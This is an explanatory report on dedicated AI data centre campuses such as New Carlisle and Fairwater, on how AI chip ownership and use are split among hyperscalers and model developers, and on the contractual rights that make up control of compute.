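# Dedicated AI data centre campuses and the control of AI compute

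## What a dedicated AI campus is, and what it means to control one

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, train and run their models mostly on hardware rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. This is based on estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. Cloud partners own "virtually all" of both companies' capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

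Much of this capacity is on dedicated campuses, which are data centre sites that an owner builds mainly or wholly for one model developer, a company that trains frontier AI models. The largest known AI site by power, at New Carlisle in Indiana, is a dedicated campus. Amazon owns it, and Anthropic is probably its only large user. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle and a second Amazon campus in Mississippi supplied about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025, though Anthropic's use of the Mississippi site is less certain. Contracts, more than ownership, determine what a developer can do with the machines and what other companies can do to the developer.

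### Why one developer needs so many chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides model training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well, which is how models learn to write code or solve science problems. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI safety law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

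An Nvidia H100, the chip that the field uses as its yardstick, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. One H100 would need about 1,600 years to get through 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand would need six days, and a million would need 14 hours. (Real training runs get only part of the rated speed out of the chips, so the true times are a few times longer.)

Epoch AI notes that a developer with the equivalent of a million H100 chips could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. This somewhat weakens the usual explanation that giant campuses exist because giant models need them. Final training runs are a small part of the load. Most of OpenAI's research compute (processing capacity) in 2024 went into experiments, and about half of all its compute in 2025 went into inference, which means running finished models for around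 a billion users.

The compute needed for inference grows with the length of the work as well as the number of users. Each token, a word or piece of a word that the model writes, requires another pass through the model, and agents that work for hours use millions of tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. None could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

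AI chips are housed together partly because of training. In a training run, thousands of chips each handle a share of the data or the model and have to swap results at every step, which requires short, very fast links. Inference doesn't require this, since different users' questions can go to different continents. The other reason is probably that a substation, a grid connection, permits and a construction crew take time to get, and a developer in a hurry would rather wait for them once than ten times. Anthropic is in a hurry. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company told investors customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Anthropic also commits to buildings before it commits to the chips that will go inside them.

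### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Companies usually describe a campus by its electric power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Roughly 1.5 million average American homes use that much power.

A campus's stated power capacity can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the chips, servers and network switches draw. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at sites of companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, so an announced "one-gigawatt campus" may hold one gigawatt of computing equipment or only about 0.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates a 10 per cent chance that even OpenAI's own figures refer to facility power.

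Campuses with the same power can also differ in computing capacity, depending on their chips. To compare them, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. With 100 MW of IT power, a campus could run about 48,000 chips from Nvidia's GB200 systems, since each accounts for about 2,090 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. Each chip has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so the total is about 121,000 H100-equivalents. The same power could run about 115,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but these are slower and would provide only about 75,000 H100-equivalents.

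New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. The campus at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle's machines, has less power, at 824 MW, but more computing capacity, at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. These figures measure capacity rather than work done. H100-equivalents are based on rated performance and leave out memory and networking, and a typical site averages 60 to 80 per cent of its power capacity.

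Epoch AI estimates capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and network equipment and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Different companies often pay for these two parts.

### From a machine to a campus

In 2020 Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI the year before, announced a supercomputer that it had built for OpenAI alone inside its Azure cloud, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. Even if each graphics chip had matched an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, the machine would have had about 1 per cent of Abilene's computing power. From 2024, companies planned whole sites around one developer. Amazon announced Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, for Anthropic in December 2024, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which includes Abilene, a month later. Epoch AI's public database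 of large AI sites started with 13, all in the United States. By December 2026 it covered 96, with a combined facility power of 19.6 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. By then developers had also begun to obtain sites without going through the cloud companies. In August 2026 Anthropic and two investors, Macquarie Asset Management and Singapore's GIC, announced a company called Theseus Infrastructure that will build sites and lease them to Anthropic.

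### The layers of a campus

The land and the grid connection are the bottom layer of a campus. A hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and data centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle) may buy the land itself. Otherwise a property developer or an investment fund owns it. Under the Theseus plan, which Macquarie (2026) announced, funds that Macquarie manages will own the platform with GIC and put up most of the equity for each project. Anthropic will be the anchor tenant. A utility delivers the power through a substation, unless the site has its own gas turbines, as some of Anthropic's planned facilities will.

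The powered shell, a building with power and cooling but no chips, stands on the land. Specialised landlords build these shells, and some of them started in bitcoin mining, which also needs a lot of cheap power. TeraWulf, one of the former miners, has a twenty-year lease for about 401 MW at a campus in Kentucky. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, counts this lease among Anthropic's arrangements.

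The chips and the network that joins them may belong to a hyperscaler, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as CoreWeave or Lambda) or a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one asset and carry the debt on it. Forkast reported that at one Texas data centre, Nvidia holds the lease on the building as well as supplying the chips, which Lambda operates and Anthropic uses.

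The cloud software runs on top of the hardware. It creates accounts, assigns jobs to machines, stores data and takes failed servers out of service. The operator is usually a hyperscaler or a neocloud, and its engineers hold the administrator's credentials. Developers have built their own software on top of the cloud software. Anthropic has a "proprietary orchestration layer" that spreads its work over four families of chips at several suppliers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Such a layer makes it easier to move work away from a supplier, but the supplier's software still runs underneath.

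The user comes last: the model developer, and behind it the businesses and individuals who send requests to its models.

### Owning, leasing, renting and using

People in the industry use the words "own", "lease", "rent" and "use" loosely, but this report distinguishes between them. The owner of a building or a chip has title to it, can pledge it to lenders, and bears the loss if its value falls. A tenant has possession of a particular building or particular chips for a fixed term, and has to run them or hire someone who will. A customer that rents compute buys a service from a cloud company, which keeps the machines, staffs the site and promises a certain capacity. Using compute means only running work on it, regardless of who has the contract.

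Anthropic uses nearly every kind of arrangement. It rents capacity from SpaceX under a cloud services agreement, leases data centre space, and leases Google-made chips from a special-purpose company that bought them. Global Data Center Hub found in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the company spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

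Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses its parent's chips and does not have to rent them from an outside supplier. However, it cannot use a large portion of Google's compute, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it elsewhere. Counts of who owns AI chips therefore differ from counts of who uses them. When a developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI's ownership figures count the chips as the cloud company's.

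### Six rights that make up control

"Control" of a campus is a bundle of rights, and contracts can hand each of them to a different party.

A developer pays for the right to use the machines, which does not include the right to exclude others. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX told investors that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while giving Anthropic access to capacity at Colossus and Colossus II. A developer on a dedicated campus expects to be the sole or nearly sole user, but it has a right to that only if a contract grants it.

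The right to reassign capacity is the right to move machines from one job to another. A developer with this right can switch chips from serving customers to research. It may lack the right when a cloud company runs the developer's models for the cloud company's own customers. Epoch AI points out that the developer may then lack operational control, which is the practical ability to decide what runs on the machines and to stop it. Suppliers may also want to reassign capacity. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, could "prioritize their own compute needs", Forlini reported.

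The right to end the contract determines how long the other rights last. The SpaceX agreement runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so it commits them for far less time than a twenty-year building lease would.

The right to inspect covers entering the halls, counting the chips and reading the records of what ran on them. A party without this right can still learn a fair amount from outside. Epoch AI finds sites on satellite images by their substations, backup generators and cooling units, and estimates IT power from the number and size of the cooling fans. But the images don't show who the tenant is, and the arrangement between developer and cloud company is often secret. The available datasets are also incomplete. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) held an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer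 performance, and Epoch AI estimated that its own data centre database covered 46 per cent of AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent.

The last right is to switch off the compute by cutting the power, disconnecting the network or suspending the customer's account. It is easier to have the ability to do this without the right, or the right without the ability, than it is with the other five. An engineer with the necessary credentials can stop a training run in minutes, whether or not the contract allows it, and any dispute over damages comes later.

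An invented campus shows how far the rights can scatter. Call it Millbrook, with 200 MW of IT power. An infrastructure fund owns the land and the shell, and a special-purpose company owns the chips. A neocloud leases both and operates the site. It has sold the entire capacity to a hyperscaler, which rents it on to a model developer. (The resale is realistic: Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.)

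| Party | Right it holds at Millbrook | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fund | End the building lease if the rent stops | Choose who uses the chips |
| Special-purpose company | Inspect the chips and their maintenance records | See which models run on them |
| Neocloud | Switch the machines off for safety or non-payment | Sell capacity to anyone else |
| Hyperscaler | Exclude other customers, and reassign up to a fifth of the machines to its own products | Enter the halls without the neocloud |
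| Model developer | Use the machines | Keep the hyperscaler from taking back that fifth |

The developer has the weakest claim of the five parties, even though its name would be on the press release. If the neocloud stops paying rent, the fund can end the lease even when the developer has paid every bill on time, unless the contract protects the developer. The fund owns the land but could not run a single computing job. A government that wanted to halt a training run that night would have to send the order to the neocloud's engineers, although the neocloud owns nothing on the site.

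## Who owns and who uses the world's AI chips

The developer at Millbrook uses every chip on the site but owns none of them. Worldwide, too, ownership of AI chips is distributed very differently from their use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the AI compute it tracks, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five AI developers with the most compute used a little under 40 per cent of the compute that was running. Google and Meta are in both groups, but neither gives its AI laboratory all the compute it owns.

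### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered since 2022 and divides them among buyers using the rules in its *Methodology*. Some chips are easy to assign, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all go to the company that designed them, and Huawei's chips all go to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because it sells to hundreds of companies and doesn't publish what each one bought.

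Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3 per cent to Meta, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's reported capital spending on equipment and buildings. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre sales in 2025 from 11 per cent to about 13 per cent, because at 11 per cent Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, which seemed wrong. Hyperscalers also get discounts of perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, so they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips than their share of revenue would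 suggest.

By this estimate, the five hyperscalers own about 60 per cent of Nvidia compute. Their share of all AI compute is higher because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Google owns the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to TPUs. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips.

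Epoch AI gave its newsletter subscribers a lower figure than 71 per cent, writing that the five companies "control about two-thirds of the world's compute", up from about 60 per cent. A double-counting error probably explains the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the early data counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The five companies' 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 71 per cent of a world total of 20 million, but 68 per cent of 21 million. This explanation may be incomplete, because Epoch AI doesn't link the correction to the change of wording, and it had already written "over 70%" in its launch announcement, dated nine days before the correction.

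The ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, but newer sales figures are available. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. That is more than half of Google's total TPU stock at the end of 2025. These shipments should not all be counted as Google's, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Once it does, the assumption that Google owns every TPU will no longer hold.

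### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the total compute five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Each estimate is a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used (millions) | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
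| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its laboratory may have had less available than OpenAI did. The ranges overlap too much to be sure which of the two had more.

Unlike the other independent developers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) owned most of the chips it used. In 2026 it rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. The site holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user, so a table of owners would not show this transfer of compute between frontier developers.

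### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is the firmest of its estimates for companies that rent chips, because it starts from OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. OpenAI didn't disclose which chips were drawing that power, so Epoch AI has to infer them.

Epoch AI first adjusts OpenAI's power figure of 1.9 GW. It lowers the figure by 1 per cent on average, because there is a small chance that it includes cooling. It also applies a factor of 1.04, because OpenAI's own count may be off and is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The result is about 1,950 MW of IT power, with a range from 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

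OpenAI mostly rents chips on long contracts, so its fleet is a mix of older and newer ones. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips added in any year resembles what Nvidia was selling about three months earlier. About two-thirds of the fleet arrived in 2025, when Nvidia's customers were moving from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to the faster Blackwell generation.

An H100 uses 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt runs 688 of them. GB200 systems, which use Blackwell chips, provide about 1,210 H100-equivalents from the same power. Epoch AI's model has roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, which gives 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Multiplying by OpenAI's 1,950 MW gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. That is a little too high because it leaves out OpenAI's older A100 chips, which do less work per watt. The full model includes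 them and gives 1.74 million.

The estimate depends at least as much on the assumption about chips as on the one about power. OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100-equivalents if all 1,950 MW ran H100s, and 2.36 million if it all ran GB200s. If the 1.9 GW figure is facility power, the estimate could drop to just over 1 million.

OpenAI's spending provides a fairly good independent check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at the prices of the time would have rented about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

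### What share of the world's compute the five developers use

The five medians add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents. To turn that into a share, we need a world total for the same date, and the share changes a lot depending on which total we use.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of these chips may not have been running yet, because they were still in boxes or in servers without power. If it takes three months to get a chip running, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were.

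If the total is 16 million, the five developers used 38 per cent of it. Dividing by the 20 million chips sold would give 31 per cent, which is too low because the 20 million includes chips still in boxes, while the developers' figure counts only running chips. Dividing by 12 million, the total under a longer delay, would give 51 per cent. That is too high because Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta start from the chips those companies bought, so a longer delay would shrink their numbers too and put the share slightly below half.

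The 6.13 million total is the sum of five uncertain estimates. Adding up the five low ends and the five high ends would exaggerate the uncertainty, since the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the total would probably lie between 5.0 and 7.3 million, or 31 to 45 per cent of 16 million. They aren't quite independent, so the real range is somewhat wider. It is safe to say that the share is probably less than half, but anything more exact than "between a third and a half" is hard to defend.

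### Where the rest goes

That leaves about 10 million H100-equivalents, for which Epoch AI offers no full breakdown. Its models do imply some of the pieces.

Meta used roughly 830,000 to choose posts and advertisements for its users. These recommender systems are large neural networks, and they are very lucrative. Google probably used around 700,000 for its own services, such as search, advertising and maps, and rented out up to 1.1 million through Google Cloud, though part of that went to Anthropic and is in the table above. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and the compute for this could equal a quarter of OpenAI's fleet, or about 430,000. Chinese companies owned about a million. Tesla had 120,000 for training.

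All of this is less than half of the 10 million. Smaller model developers, businesses that run freely downloadable models, makers of image and video generators, biologists and national laboratories must account for most of the rest. Many of them rent from neoclouds, of which there are dozens. Nvidia reports that about 15 per cent of its data centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", meaning projects supported by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that companies seem to own most of these projects, so this category overlaps with the neoclouds.

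### How far to trust the estimates

The estimate for Anthropic starts from 1.4 GW of capacity, a figure from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI was advertising its lead at the time, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI allows for this with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

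Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute in 2025, about 42 per cent of OpenAI's bill, while the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. It seems more likely that this gap reflects timing and prices than that the memo overstates Anthropic's power. Much of Anthropic's capacity probably arrived late in the year, after most of the 2025 bills, and Amazon's and Google's chips probably cost less to rent than Nvidia's. If Anthropic had only 42 per cent of OpenAI's compute, it would have had some 730,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi alone probably supplied 500,000 to 700,000, which would leave hardly any room for the large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs that Anthropic was also renting.

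The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are weaker because they depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half, or 46 per cent overall, though the true share could be anywhere from 32 to 67 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported almost $17 billion in shared costs for 2025, mostly for AI research. This gives the estimate some support, as it is close to the $19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development. For Meta, Epoch AI uses a share of about half, based partly on analysts' offhand remarks on a podcast, and describes its own range as "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

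Epoch AI also counts compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. When Amazon or Google serves Claude to its own cloud customers, Anthropic pays for the compute, and Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. When Microsoft served OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute, and Epoch AI probably leaves it out. If both companies' compute were counted the same way, OpenAI's lead would be larger than the table shows.

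The ownership figures have a different weakness. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and a growing number of chips belong to joint ventures or special-purpose companies. Outside investors own part of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for instance, but Epoch AI counts all of it as SpaceXAI's. This is reasonable for Epoch AI's stated aim of describing who controls the compute, but it means the 71 per cent is not a reliable measure of who holds legal title to the chips or who would bear any losses on them.

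In one respect, 71 per cent is probably too low as a measure of the hyperscalers' control of AI compute, because they rent chips as well as own them. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts all of them as CoreWeave's. But two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 45 and 20 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026.

### Why the developers' share should rise, and what would stop it

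OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 per cent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects this share to grow quickly because the two companies' compute is growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

If both companies quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share grows by a third each year. Starting from 20 per cent, it would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 per cent within five. Before then, they would run out of chips to take over from others and could grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones, which is a much tighter limit. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute, the whole industry's capital spending would have to more than double every year from perhaps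 $1 trillion in 2027, which is already almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI were itself making the economy grow much faster.

Figures from autumn 2026 suggest that the limit may arrive sooner. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Because chips are getting cheaper per unit of computing power, the two developers' compute should be growing faster than their spending. If the world's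 stock of compute grows 2.5 times a year and the two developers keep quadrupling theirs, they would pass 80 per cent of it by the end of 2028 instead of 2030.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and says new chips are so much better than old ones that the older stock soon adds little to the total. But taking half of new capacity would bring the two companies to at most half of the total, so their share of new chips would have to keep rising in 2028 for them to hold a majority.

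AI developers might not easily obtain more of the existing capacity, because other customers hold much of it under long contracts. Epoch AI warns that freeing it could be slow and expensive. The hourly price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Google expected to give its cloud business just over half of its machine-learning compute in 2026, about the same as the year before, so there is little sign of it handing over its own share to outside developers. SpaceXAI did open Colossus 1 to outside use, but it was the smallest of the five companies and had more compute than it could profitably use itself. Google has no such surplus.

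## Campuses that a cloud provider builds and owns for one developer

The largest developers get cloud companies to build new capacity for them instead of waiting for existing chips to become available. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the clearest example. Amazon bought the land, put up the buildings and filled them with its own Trainium chips, and it rents the computing power to Anthropic. The campus is part of Project Rainier, the Trainium clusters that Amazon set up with Anthropic at several sites.

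### From farmland to a gigawatt

Amazon was talking to electric utilities about a site within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to Weise and Metz's *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*. A subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power suggested farmland 15 miles west of South Bend, and Amazon owned it by early 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that construction started well before the groundbreaking ceremony on 30 September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, crews began clearing land in February 2024, two months before the plans became public and six months before they got final approval.

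In October 2025 Amazon announced that Rainier was operating with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. That month the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said about 500,000 were running in Indiana, so nearly all of Rainier's chips must have been in New Carlisle's first seven buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has since more than doubled in size.

| Buildings running | Date | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Capital cost |
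|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | June 2025 | 300,000 | 398 | $15.1 billion |
| 1–11 | December 2025 | 471,000 | 626 | $23.7 billion |
| 1–16 | March 2026 | 686,000 | 910 | $34.5 billion |
| 1–18 | October 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| 1–32 | March 2028 (projected) | 1,746,000 | 1,925 | $72.9 billion |

For most of these dates, Epoch AI relies on rules of thumb, such as that a building starts running about five months after its roof is complete. The dates may be too early, because satellite images don't show whether there are chips inside. In September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues wrote in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Amazon's three large campuses for Anthropic looked finished from above but probably weren't earning any meaningful revenue yet, because Amazon had had trouble assembling the Trainium systems. The October 2026 figure is uncertain for the same reason. In the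 latest images, from June, buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but crews were still working on the generators and cooling.

The 2028 projection is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that foundations for the next 14 buildings were visible in May 2026 and adds 22 months, which is how long the first 16 buildings took from a similar stage. But its own timeline describes the same land as bare in June 2026, so the date could slip. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity will rise by 113 per cent and power by only 86 per cent because it expects these buildings to hold Trainium3 chips.

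### Why the campus costs more than $11 billion

News reports usually put the cost of New Carlisle at $11 billion. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) used this figure when seven buildings were open. The figure comes from a tax deal, reported by Weise and Metz, in which Amazon promised to spend that amount on 16 buildings. Epoch AI's cost estimate for 16 buildings is more than three times as high.

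The difference is probably the chips. Epoch AI doesn't itemise its estimate for New Carlisle, but at its usual prices per gigawatt, the first 16 buildings (0.91 GW) would cost $10.9 billion for the site and $23.7 billion for the equipment. The site figure is almost exactly what Amazon promised the county in the tax deal. The match may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that Amazon's promise covered the buildings and left out most of the equipment.

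Even so, $39.3 billion may be too high. Epoch AI's estimate works out at the same price per megawatt as its estimates for two Microsoft campuses full of Nvidia chips. Amazon designs Trainium itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's markup on it, so it probably spends less per megawatt than Microsoft.

As the owner, Amazon also gets the tax breaks. A 50-year state sales tax exemption and county tax breaks could together save it around $8 billion over the coming decades.

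### What "dedicated" means at New Carlisle

Amazon built the complex "exclusively" to train and run Anthropic's models, according to a CNBC report that OODA Loop reproduced. That describes Amazon's purpose but doesn't establish whether Anthropic has a legal right to keep others out. Amazon's announcement presented Rainier as part of EC2, its ordinary computer rental service, and didn't mention any exclusive right. Prasad Kalyanaraman, an Amazon vice president, told Weise and Metz that the company expected to use the clusters "for multiple needs". He meant serving models as well as training them, and didn't say whose customers the models would serve.

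Anthropic also influenced the design of Trainium2. Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, had few users. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, then developed Trainium2 with Anthropic's engineers and tailored it to huge complexes like New Carlisle.

Ontiveros and colleagues explain why Trainium2 suits Anthropic despite being slower than Nvidia's chips. An Nvidia GB200 can do 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, almost four times Trainium2's 667 trillion, but its memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory) is only 2.75 times as high. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) from memory, so it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of tokens, because the model has to write out all its attempts. Anthropic was scaling up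 reinforcement learning more aggressively than other developers, so it cared about memory bandwidth per dollar, where Trainium2 did well.

Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that by September 2025, Anthropic was taking part in every design decision about Trainium and was in effect using Annapurna as its own chip design partner. But Amazon still owns the chips and can rent or sell them to Anthropic's competitors.

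### The other Rainier sites and what the chips do

A person familiar with the project told Albergotti (*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, 2025) that Rainier extends across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Weise and Metz had earlier listed Mississippi as a site and Pennsylvania and North Carolina as possible ones. Amazon has confirmed that Rainier has several sites, but its announcement named only the one in Indiana.

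Amazon expected Claude to be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE took this as a forecast for New Carlisle alone, which is probably wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for the campus that December is equivalent to about 720,000 Trainium2 chips, so more than a quarter of the million would have been elsewhere.

Ontiveros and colleagues thought the three large campuses, with over 1.3 GW of IT power between them, were solely for training. But less than two months later, Albergotti reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference. Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. This suggests Anthropic has the right to reassign capacity, at least among its own jobs. Switching between the two also makes economic sense, since chips reserved for daytime users would otherwise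 sit idle at night.

There is no newer public figure for the split between training and inference at Rainier. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that inference made up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue in autumn 2026, but that share covers all of AWS's customers and is weak evidence of how much training Anthropic does.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has similar campuses, called Fairwater, where OpenAI is a major customer. The site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has 446,000 H100-equivalents and 369 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. The site near Atlanta has 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Its Nvidia chips give it nearly as much computing capacity as New Carlisle with about 60 per cent of the power. Microsoft owns the chips at both sites, but it rents the Atlanta site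 from QTS, the data centre company that built it. Epoch AI expects the Wisconsin site to reach 4.5 million H100-equivalents by mid-2028, more than two and a half times its projection for New Carlisle.

OpenAI shares these sites with other users. Microsoft's AI data centres power OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI group, its Copilot assistants and "many more" workloads, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI was one of Fairwater's largest customers and that the developers Mistral and xAI would also use it. Nobody has published OpenAI's share, and Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft only as "likely" users. On this evidence, Fairwater is better described as a shared network with OpenAI as a very large customer than as OpenAI's campus.

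Microsoft could probably reassign the machines without much technical difficulty. It owns the chips, it already runs several customers' work on the network, and most AI software runs on Nvidia hardware. It would also find other customers quickly, since it was still turning them away in September 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161*). But its contract with OpenAI determines whether it may take capacity back, and Microsoft's announcements about Fairwater don't cover that.

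### What each side gets

Ontiveros and colleagues argued that Microsoft's AI cloud had outgrown Amazon's entirely because of OpenAI, and Amazon invested in Anthropic to get a large anchor customer for its own AI cloud. A new chip needs such a customer more than an established chip does, because large orders spread the cost of designing it and a demanding user finds its faults.

Amazon also saves money by using its own chips and buildings. According to Millward, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower when it gets capacity from neoclouds than when it leases data centres long-term.

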